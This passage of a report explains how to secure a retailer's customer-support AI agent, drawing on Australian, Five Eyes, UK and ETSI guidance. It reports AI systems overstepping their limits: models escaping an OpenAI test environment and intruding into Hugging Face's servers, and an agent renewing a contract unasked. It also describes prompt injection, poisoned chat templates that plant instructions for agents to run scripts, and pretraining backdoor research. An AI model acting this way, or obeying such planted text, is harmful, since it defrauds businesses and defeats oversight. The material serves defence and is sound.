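The framework sets priority phases but lets organisations choose how to achieve the outcomes. iTnews reported that identity services and the devices that connect a network to the internet come before business systems and staff laptops. The agency has also replaced the single maturity rating with a separate rating for each area. Epic IT lists security monitoring, incident response planning, vulnerability scanning, network segmentation and backup validation among the new core actions, which closes some of the gaps in the old list. All of these would help the retailer, but its agent is a business system, so it would probably not be among the first things the retailer worked on.

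In June Chris Horlyck, the agency's head of cyber security resilience, told iTnews that the agency would probably begin to deprecate the Essential Eight in 12 months (mid-2027) and retire it in 24 (mid-2028). As of the October release, there was no date for the new framework to become mandatory. Government agencies will be assessed against both frameworks in 2027. The transition guide advises organisations not to start work just to reach an Essential Eight target, unless an obligation still requires it or it addresses a material risk.

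The format would make it easy to add the chapter on agents that Horlyck raised as a possibility in June. Until that chapter exists, an organisation has to work out which outcomes apply to agents. For example, "Only verified users get access" extends naturally to software agents, but only if the organisation recognises them as users.

ASD Essentials is also for government bodies, critical infrastructure and large businesses. The agency published a handbook for small businesses the same month, with four main actions: multi-factor authentication, rapid updates, regular backups and staff training. Following all four gives a small business good basic security but doesn't specifically limit what its AI agent can do.

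### Whether AI needs a separate list

The Five Eyes agencies argue for keeping AI security inside established frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so most ways of attacking them are familiar, and they exchange information with the systems around them. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then exploits the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An AI team checking only the model and a conventional security team checking only the transactions might both find nothing wrong, so someone has to examine both. However, the agencies acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents.

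Haber reaches a similar conclusion from the Essential Eight itself. In Haber's view most AI environments consist of data, identities and automation that depends on privileges, and the eight measures already contain principles for all of these. Extending them would let organisations build on work they have done and language their managers know. This is a strong argument for agents, whose most expensive mistakes tend to involve excessive access. (BeyondTrust sells products for managing identities and privileges, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.)

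The proposal is weaker on attacks through text. Haber suggests backups as a remedy for both data poisoning and prompt injection. Restoring an earlier version of the model can help after poisoning, but injection usually leaves the model unchanged, so the restored model would be just as vulnerable.

Ghaith Kayed's "Essential Ten", published in IDM, adds two measures to the original eight because Kayed considers models and training data a new class of asset. The proposal covers testing, provenance, monitoring for drift (gradual changes in a model's behaviour), securing the pipeline that produces the model, and validating training data. The two new measures come much closer to covering a poisoned fine-tuned model than any broader reading of the original eight would.

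Kayed's changes to the original eight, however, mostly address attackers who use AI, such as by detecting AI-generated malware. None of the ten explicitly covers what an agent may do. A retailer could test its model and trace its data but still give the agent access to every customer's orders.

The UK government made the case for a fully separate standard, and ETSI turned its code into EN 304 223. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that AI has "distinct differences to software", both in how organisations manage its data and in the attacks it faces. A separate document can divide duties between the developers and operators of models, and a buyer can name it in a contract. It also alerts people to attacks they have never heard of. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, gives the example of a business that falls victim to prompt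 injection without having known it was possible. Such a business is unlikely to find the risk by rereading its general framework.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. The UK's cyber agency co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, which lists both the British code and ETSI's standard as further reading. All sides would keep patching and multi-factor authentication for AI systems. They disagree about whether an assessment of ordinary IT should also cover models, who in an organisation does the work, and how many documents the organisation has to follow.

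Changing an established list can also make organisations appear to go backwards when their security has not got worse. Horlyck acknowledged an old complaint that this happened under the Essential Eight when the agency added new threats to existing maturity levels. Haber's extensions would have had the same effect on anyone who used AI. But according to Epic IT, the agency will not update the maturity model again, so the choice is now between adding AI to the existing chapters of ASD Essentials and writing a new chapter.

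The best arrangement is probably a single security programme with a short section specifically on AI. The Information Security Manual already works this way, with controls on agents next to those for other software. Relying on general principles to cover AI is riskier, because assessors tend to check what is written down and a busy shop owner could read "least privilege" without thinking to check the refund tool. A separate AI programme would duplicate a lot of work on accounts, suppliers and incidents, and could miss attacks that move between AI and other systems.

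### A retailer that already meets the Essential Eight

Suppose the retailer has reached Level Two on all eight measures before it launches its support agent. A customer then sends the email with the hidden refund instruction, and the agent pays out $200. All eight measures worked as intended, but they didn't prevent the payment, and restoring the order database from last night's backup won't recover the money.

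The gaps are easier to see practice by practice.

| Practice | What the retailer already has | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Regular scans that find its servers and software | A list of its models, datasets, prompts and the agent's tools |
| Provenance | Approved programs on workstations and internet-facing servers | Checks on the downloaded model and on conversations it uses for training |
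| Access | Multi-factor authentication for staff and few administrators | Limits on which orders the agent can see and which refunds it can issue |
| Human approval | Nothing for the agent's actions | A rule on which refunds need a person |
| Testing | Scans for missing patches | Attempts to manipulate the agent through emails and help pages |
| Logging | Records of administrator access and of programs allowed or blocked | Records of what the agent read and which tools it called |
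| Recovery | Backups it has practised restoring | A known good model version and a way to switch off refunds |

Under one of the September controls, a tool call should need the permissions of both the user and the agent. Suppose a logged-in customer may see only her own orders, and the agent may look up orders but not, for example, change prices. In her conversation, the agent can then only look up her orders. If an instruction told the agent to fetch another customer's address from the order database, the database would reject the request, however persuasive the instruction was. The model could still leak an address it had memorised in training.

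Approval is harder, because the Australian Signals Directorate gives actions that "initiate financial commitments" as an example of what needs human oversight. A strict reading would include every refund. If 2% of the 20,000 daily conversations ended in a refund, staff would have to approve 400 a day. At two minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work, and reviewers would soon approve them without reading them. The retailer could reasonably approve small refunds automatically, within a daily total, and send larger or unusual ones to a person. It would accept some fraud in return for speed, as shops already do with returns.

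Most of the missing pieces belong in the code around the model, which the agency calls the "harness". It published guidance on the harness in September. According to Epic IT's summary, the guidance says this is the part of an agentic system that an organisation can most directly govern. The retailer didn't train the original model and can't make it immune to manipulation, but its programmers wrote the refund function and the order lookup and can change both without waiting for the model's publisher.

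## Listing the parts of an AI system and checking where they came from

An organisation can only protect, test or replace the parts of an AI system that it knows about, so the first step is an inventory. It then has to check the provenance of each part, meaning whether it came from its apparent publisher and whether anyone changed it on the way. These checks take little effort, and they catch tampered files, impostors and a good deal of malware. They can't show whether a genuine model already had a backdoor when its publisher released it.

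### The inventory

Besides the inventory itself, ETSI requires organisations to have processes and tools to track their assets, authenticate them and control their versions. For the retailer's support agent, the inventory should cover at least:

- models: the downloaded model, every fine-tuned version, and any smaller model that helps search the help pages;
- datasets: the conversations used for fine-tuning, and the examples used for testing;
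- prompts: the system prompt and any templates that add text to it;
- tools: the order lookup and the refund function, with their limits;
- connected systems: the order database, the payment provider, the support mailbox and the help-page editor;
- software: the program that runs the model and the libraries it depends on.

Each entry needs a version, a location and an owner, preferably a named person with the authority to switch that component off. Connections are the easiest part to leave out. Anyone who can edit a help page can add text that the model will read, so a marketing contractor with a login to the help-page editor has some influence over refunds. A list of servers wouldn't show this. Prompts are also easy to overlook because they look like settings, but changing one sentence about refund policy can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model would. ETSI recommends, but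 doesn't require, an audit log of prompt changes.

The inventory also has to include AI that nobody approved. A support worker may paste customer emails into a free chatbot to draft replies, or a manager may connect an AI note-taker to the company calendar. The retailer can find some of this in expense claims, browser extensions, network logs and the list of outside apps that staff have connected to their work accounts. It should also ask staff what they use and promise not to punish anyone for answering, since people who expect punishment will use these tools on their own phones instead.

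Suppliers also add AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) advises organisations to seek information on AI features added to systems they already use. If the retailer's helpdesk software gained a "summarise" button in its last update, customer emails may now be going to a company the retailer has never heard of. Someone has to decide whether to approve, replace or block each use of AI that is found.

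### Hashes and signatures

Many open-weight models reach their users through Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets, so the retailer first has to find the right page. On 7 May 2026 a security company found malicious code in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. A script in the repository fetched software that steals passwords and other data from Windows machines, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The fake had reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that someone had inflated the numbers. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine, and it is safer to follow a link from the publisher's own website.

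The retailer then calculates the file's hash with an algorithm such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character value, and compares it with the hash the publisher released. A match doesn't rule out changes made before publication, as NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a later edition of the Australian guidance, also points out.

The source of the published hash also matters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. But an intruder who could replace a model file could probably also replace the hash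 displayed beside it, so the retailer should get the hash from somewhere else if it can, such as the publisher's website.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder at the hosting site could swap the file and its hash but couldn't produce a valid signature for the new file without the private key. A valid signature is therefore evidence of who released the file and that it hasn't been changed since it was signed. The retailer still needs the genuine public key, and a publisher can unknowingly sign a harmful file.

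ETSI requires developers to release hashes so that recipients can verify that shared components are authentic. The standard doesn't mention signatures or explicitly require recipients to compare the hashes, although the general duty to authenticate assets probably covers that comparison.

### File formats that can run code

Some model files can run code when loaded. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models built with the PyTorch library, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can add one that downloads malware when someone loads the model.

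A safetensors file contains only a header and blocks of numbers called tensors. The header gives each tensor's name, shape and position. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file has no code to execute. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends non-executable formats wherever possible because they rarely have significant downsides.

Even so, dangerous code can arrive in the same folder as a safe file. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found models on Hugging Face whose configuration file pointed to an attacker's Python code. Loading one with the "trust_remote_code" option on would have run that code before the program read any weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). One of the models had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The retailer should leave the option off and choose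 a model that works without it.

Attackers have hidden malware in models stored as GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five abused the chat template, a short script that assembles the system prompt, the user's message and other text into the sequence the model reads.

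In two of the five models, the attacker had attached a Windows trojan after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan if the user pasted it into PowerShell. In the other three, when a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs did not flag the files. The scan found only five such repositories out of 3.27 million, but it looked for suspicious templates and surplus bytes, so it would not have found poisoned weights.

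Safetensors loaders refuse files with surplus bytes, which rules out the attached trojan. But safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file. An attacker who wanted refunds could instead add an instruction to the template for the retailer's model to approve any claim containing a certain word. The retailer therefore has to hash every file in the folder and have someone read the template.

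Hashes also help people recognise files known to be bad. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one model was still available from Ollama, another distribution service. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the copy without downloading it, by matching its listed SHA-256 value to the malicious file's.

### Version pinning and the LiteLLM compromise

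The two models with the trojan had harmless templates until the attacker replaced them on 26 November. A server that fetched the latest version whenever it restarted would have picked up the new ones. The retailer can prevent this by pinning, which means naming one exact version so that its software fetches only that version. On Hugging Face this means giving the identifier of a commit, a single saved state of the repository, because the label "main" always points to the newest state. For a software package it means giving a version number, ideally with the file's hash.

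Pinning made a large difference when an attacker compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets developers send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, the attacker uploaded a malicious version to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and a second one soon afterwards. Both versions appear to have searched the victim's machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the maintainers believe the compromise started with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their build process.

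Anyone who installed LiteLLM in that window without specifying a version could have received the malicious code, including people who had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent framework that depended on it. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because the maintainers had pinned its dependencies. Checking the hash on PyPI would not have helped a new user, since PyPI would have listed the hash of the malicious file. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the malicious code. The maintainers later made this comparison for 20 earlier releases and found them clean. They also now sign their container images.

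Pinning also blocks security fixes. The Essential Eight's 48-hour limit for critical fixes still makes sense for the software around a model, so someone has to watch for new versions, review them and update the pin. Waiting even a day before installing routine releases would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM packages.

### Bills of materials and poorly documented parts

An AI bill of materials records many of a system's parts and their origins in a machine-readable format. It typically lists each model's name, version, supplier, licence and hash, along with any earlier model it derives from and the datasets used to train it. It also lists software packages and their versions, including packages that other packages depend on. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for ordinary software bills of materials, both have fields for models and datasets.

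In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate described AI bills of materials as "emerging". The later edition of its guidance, which agencies from seven other countries joined, tells organisations to "require and maintain" one or an equivalent. The main benefit is being able to find a component quickly during an incident. On 24 March a company with an up-to-date bill of materials for each system could have searched them all for the two LiteLLM versions in seconds, instead of logging in to its servers to look. But a supplier can leave parts out of a bill of materials, and the hashes in it only confirm the parts it lists.

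ETSI doesn't explicitly require a bill of materials, but it has rules for models and components that are "not well-documented or secured". An operator that uses one must justify the choice in writing, for example by explaining that no other supplier existed. Developers and operators "shall" also put mitigating controls in place and assess that component's risks. These rules apply to many open-weight models, because their publishers often describe the training data only in general terms.

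### Records of training data

ETSI says developers who use publicly available training data "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The documentation "should" include at least the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection. Because these details are only recommended, a developer could conform with a vaguer record, but it would then struggle to tell whether its data included a page later reported as poisoned.

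The download time matters because web pages change. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. In a split-view attack, someone takes over addresses on the list, for example by buying expired domain names, and changes the content after the dataset's creators have checked it. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M this way for about $60. That would be roughly 40,000 images.

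Until recently, it was uncertain whether such a small share could matter. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the finished model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

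The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is the part the retailer controls. The researchers taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The retailer therefore can't count on its roughly 600,000 conversations a month to offset a few hundred fake refund claims with five-star ratings. It should keep the account, date and rating for every conversation it trains on, and save a hashed copy of each month's dataset, so it can later find and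 remove whatever a suspicious group of accounts contributed.

The number 250 has large caveats. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and not very useful to a thief. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far its training has progressed, as well as on its size.

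A later experiment addresses two of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in a real request. With this trigger and 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of symbols instead, the rate was 10.5%.

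A backdoor that makes a model take actions can survive clean training, but it seems to need far more poisoned data than one that makes the model output gibberish. The 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't test that few documents with the much stronger file-path trigger.

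It is hard to say how often attackers poison AI data. In 2025 a publication by the Australian Signals Directorate repeated a research finding that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. A later edition changed the figure to "several organisations". Since poisoning is hard to detect, a survey can only count the organisations that believe it has happened to them.

### A hidden trigger in a genuine file

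Suppose the publisher of the retailer's model unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages. The retailer finds the right repository, the hashes match, the signature is valid, the format can't run code, and the version is pinned. None of these checks detects the trigger planted by those pages, because the file is exactly what the publisher released.

Ordinary quality tests probably won't find a backdoor either. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks and never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of harmless prompts. Testing the downloaded model's behaviour is still worthwhile, but the tester would have to happen to try the right trigger. The publisher can't rely on filtering its data, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a poisoning attack that got past filters even when the filters had an exact description of how it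 worked. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and check what an agent does, because even a perfectly hidden backdoor has to issue a command before it can cause damage.

### The retailer's download

The retailer follows the link from the publisher's website to the repository. It chooses the safetensors version and downloads one specific commit to an isolated machine that holds no customer data or passwords. A programmer calculates each file's SHA-256 hash, compares it with the publisher's list, and checks the signature if there is one. The programmer then reads the chat template and saves a reviewed copy, which the agent will use from then on.

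If the retailer wants a compressed version to save money, it should make one itself from the files it has checked. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once someone compresses it to GGUF. This attack can still work when the retailer does the compression, so the retailer also has to hash and test the exact file that will run. It then copies everything to its own storage, and its servers load the model only from there.

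At the end it should have a record like this one, in which all the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and use | Head of customer support; support agent only |
| Source | Publisher's official repository, reached from its website on 1 December 2026 |
| Version | Full commit identifier; automatic updates off |
| Files | 14 files, each with its SHA-256 value; all match the list on the publisher's website |
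| Signature | None offered |
| Format | Safetensors; "trust_remote_code" off |
| Chat template | Read and approved by a named programmer; hash of the approved copy |
| Changes | Fine-tuned on November's conversations; hashes of the dataset and of the resulting model |
| Software | Bill of materials with 212 packages, all pinned by version and hash |
| Publisher's training data | "Publicly available web data"; no list of sources or collection dates |
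| Justification and risk assessment | No better-documented model met the need; refund ceiling enforced in code; summary on the customer help pages |
| Tests | Date and results for the exact file in use |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or when the publisher reports a flaw |

The entry on the publisher's training data is the weakest, and the retailer can't improve it because it never sees the web pages the publisher collected. The retailer therefore has to write its risk assessment on the assumption that the model might misbehave. A thorough record would take perhaps a day or two for the first model and much less for the next, since most of the hashing and package listing can be automated.

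## Limiting what the system can reach and who can reach it

The retailer has to assume that its model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, whether because of a hidden trigger, a malicious email or an ordinary mistake. The damage depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, which limits the damage even if the model fails to detect the attack. Other controls keep outsiders away from the model's weights, its training data and its interface.

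### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that an attacker with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. The system that receives the program's request checks the program's permissions and grants a request it would have refused if it had come directly from the attacker.

In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays. It reviews those permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then uses a minor tool to send the agent carefully worded requests. The payments go through because the agent has the right to approve them, even though the attacker does not.

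In ordinary software, programmers can stop people from misusing a program's access by passing along the identity of whoever made the request and checking that person's permissions too. This is harder with a language model, because a single action may draw on a customer's email, a help page and a tool's output. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that act on someone else's behalf. Designers should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk left after safeguards, the job may not suit a language model.

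### Identity, credentials and tools

A separate identity lets the support agent log in to the order database with its own credentials instead of an employee's account or a key shared with other software. The log then shows which agent made each request, and the retailer can lock out one agent without stopping the rest. The Five Eyes agencies recommend refusing access to any agent or key not listed in the organisation's register.

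Credentials should be narrow and short-lived. When a customer opens a conversation, the retailer's software could request a token that lets the agent read that customer's orders, and nothing else, for 15 minutes. A thief who copied the token would get at most 15 minutes' access to that customer's orders, whereas a permanent database password would expose every order until somebody noticed the theft. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also advises keeping longer-lived credentials out of the model's context, the text it works from. If the surrounding code attaches the credential to each request, the credential stays out of the context and the model can't reveal it.

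An approved tool list helps much more if the tools are narrow. An attacker who fools the model can get the whole database through a tool that runs any query, but much less through a function that takes an order number and returns that order's status. For refunds, the model could supply an order number and a reason, and ordinary code could calculate the amount from the price paid. The list should also specify each tool's version, because an update can give a read-only connector the power to change data. The agent shouldn't be free to find its own tools. The Five Eyes agencies warn that models tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under familiar-looking names.

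The order database and refund service should check permissions every time the agent acts. If the retailer withdraws the agent's refund permission at 10:05 because something looks wrong, an agent that relies on a check from 8:00 will keep issuing refunds. Each check can also confirm that this customer placed the order, that the retailer has not already refunded it, and that the amount is within the limits.

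OpenAI gives an example of an action that could pass such checks and still be wrong. An invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The vendor and amount may both be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to enter into a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

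Few people object to these measures in principle. Wallsten reports in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that scoped credentials, least privilege and a policy layer in ordinary code were among the measures that respondents to a NIST consultation on agents requested most often.

### Isolation

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after compromising an agent. The retailer could run its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which software can reach only approved files and addresses. This agent needs access to the model, the order lookup, the refund service, the help pages and the mail system, but not to payroll, other agents or the open internet. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

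Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. This is a bigger problem for coding agents, which often need new software and connections, than for a support agent with five fixed connections.

Sandboxes can also fail. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains that in the OpenAI test behind July's Hugging Face intrusion, the models escaped their test environment partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and a support agent that can't run code is much less likely to do something similar. Still, the retailer should keep passwords and customer files that the agent doesn't need off the agent's servers.

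The UK's NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends that organisations first assess how much autonomy a system needs, then use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access.

### Why filters are weaker than permissions

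Many vendors sell filters that scan incoming text for prompt injection. They often advertise that these catch 95% of attacks, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once after trying 14 wordings, and over a 99% chance after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But attackers learn from their failures, and anyone can practice on the public version of the retailer's model.

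Filters also block harmless messages. If a filter wrongly stopped 1% of the retailer's 20,000 daily conversations, 200 customers a day would have to wait for a person.

Removing a permission works however the attacker words the message. If the agent has no way to change a delivery address, no email can get it to change one. David C therefore wants designers to focus on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and warns them about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Filters are still worth having because they catch some attempts with little effort, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend them. But having a filter is a poor reason to give the agent a permission that would otherwise be too dangerous.

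### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

Some permissions that are fairly safe separately are dangerous in combination. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in that content telling the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because even loading an image from an outside website can carry data to whoever runs the site.

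In 2025 researchers demonstrated such a flaw in GitHub's official MCP server, which connects AI agents to the code-hosting site through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Willison, the server could read public issue reports, which an attacker could write, read a user's private code, and submit proposed changes in a way that exposed that code. Each function had a legitimate use, but together they let an attacker steal private code. Willison lists 16 other products with flaws of this type since April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

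Willison's rule is about stolen data, so it can miss refund fraud, in which the agent pays out money without revealing any secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this by broadening two of the three properties: access to private data now includes access to sensitive systems, and the ability to communicate externally now includes the ability to change anything. Meta advises giving an agent at most two of the three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, for example, searches the web and knows the user's private details, so a person has to confirm every booking.

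The retailer's agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, sees order records, and sends replies and refunds. It has to read emails, but the retailer can restrict the data it sees. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This has much the same effect as the Australian control that requires a tool call to have both the user's and the agent's permissions. An instruction hidden in an email could extract only what the customer who sent it could already look up.

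The help pages the agent reads are a risk because someone else writes them. An attacker who edited one could tell the agent to send every customer's details to an outside address. The retailer should therefore let the agent reply only to the customer's registered address, and should block links to other websites and images from them in those replies.

### People who approve without reading

Meta acknowledges that a design can follow its rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once per session, the study replaced the text of a permission request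 with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who approve quickly may also get through more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee approving real payments. Anthropic was also promoting its automated check. Even if the true refusal rate for refunds were several times higher, the retailer would be unwise to rely on human approval alone.

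Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who reject a plan probably want the work done differently, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to occasional, substantial questions. This favours asking staff about a few larger refunds instead of every small one.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The retailer's approval screen should take these facts, the delivery record and the customer's earlier refunds directly from the order system. A summary from the agent would be a poor substitute, because a model that an attacker has fooled may well write a convincing one. The retailer could also insert an obviously bad test request occasionally to check whether reviewers still read the requests.

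An automated check could review the remaining refunds, but one that blocks 89% of bad actions lets 11% through. OpenAI advises against relying only on such checks to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Weights, training data and the model's interface

The retailer's fine-tuned weights need protection mainly because they may have memorised customers' details. Only the account that runs the model and one or two administrators need to read the weights file. Encryption protects the weights if a disk or backup is stolen, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to run the model.

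Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because the model file is so large. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the agent handles 20,000 conversations a day and its replies average 10 kilobytes per conversation, they total 200 megabytes a day, so the model is as large as 70 days of replies. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day would leave plenty of room for replies to customers, and copying the model would take two weeks.

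Confidential computing goes further by using special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from more than 20 experts and leaders, ranks it fourth in importance, just behind permission frameworks for agents, and ranks tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights eighth. The paper is mostly about frontier AI, which state attackers may want to steal. A retailer with a fine-tuned public model can reasonably do without special hardware.

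ETSI requires a separate development environment, which helps protect both the retailer's training data and its live system. If the live servers can't read the stored training conversations, an attacker who breaks in through the agent can't reach them through those servers. Programmers don't need keys to the live system if they test new prompts with invented orders and a refund function that pays nobody. Few people should be able to add training data, and only reviewed models and prompts should move from development to the live system.

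ETSI also requires developers who offer a programming interface to external customers or collaborators to protect it against attacks, and suggests rate limits as one option. The retailer's chat window probably doesn't count as such an interface, but a competitor could still use its answers to build an imitation of the model. Suppose each account may send 60 messages an hour, more than almost any customer needs. One account would take about 70 days to collect 100,000 answers, but 70 accounts could do it in a day, so the retailer also needs a limit on new accounts and an alert for unusual total message volume. The model server should accept requests only from the support software, since anyone who could contact it directly would bypass these limits.

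### The support agent's permissions

The retailer could enforce these permissions in ordinary code. The amounts are invented.

| Function | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Read the current customer's orders | See other customers' orders or full card numbers |
| Refunds | Pay up to $100 automatically, and up to $200 once a person approves | Refund an order twice, exceed the price paid, or choose a different card |
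| Replies | Write to the customer's registered address | Add other recipients, outside links or images |
| Help pages | Read them | Edit them |
| Everything else | Nothing | Browse the web, run code, or change prices, addresses or its own permissions |

The registered address matters because anyone can forge the sender of an email. If someone writes in another customer's name, any reply or refund still goes to the real customer.

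Suppose the retailer makes 340 small refunds averaging $40 and 60 larger ones averaging $150 on a normal day, or $22,600 in total. If each review takes two minutes, staff need two hours to review the 60 larger refunds, compared with more than 13 hours for all 400. A daily cap of $30,000 on total refunds would leave some room for busy days.

The worst case should assume that the checks on individual orders fail too.

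| Limits in force | Largest possible loss in a day |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund, with any number per conversation | No fixed limit |
| $200 per refund, one per conversation | 20,000 × $200 = $4 million |
| $100 per automatic refund, one per conversation, if staff reject all larger ones | 20,000 × $100 = $2 million |
| Any of these, with a cap of $30,000 on total refunds | $30,000 |

The $200 ceiling applies to each refund, so without a limit per conversation, a single email could get the agent to issue 50 refunds. The $4 million and $2 million figures would also rise if attackers opened extra conversations. The cap works regardless of how many conversations they open or how carefully staff read, and it reduces the $4 million by more than 99%.

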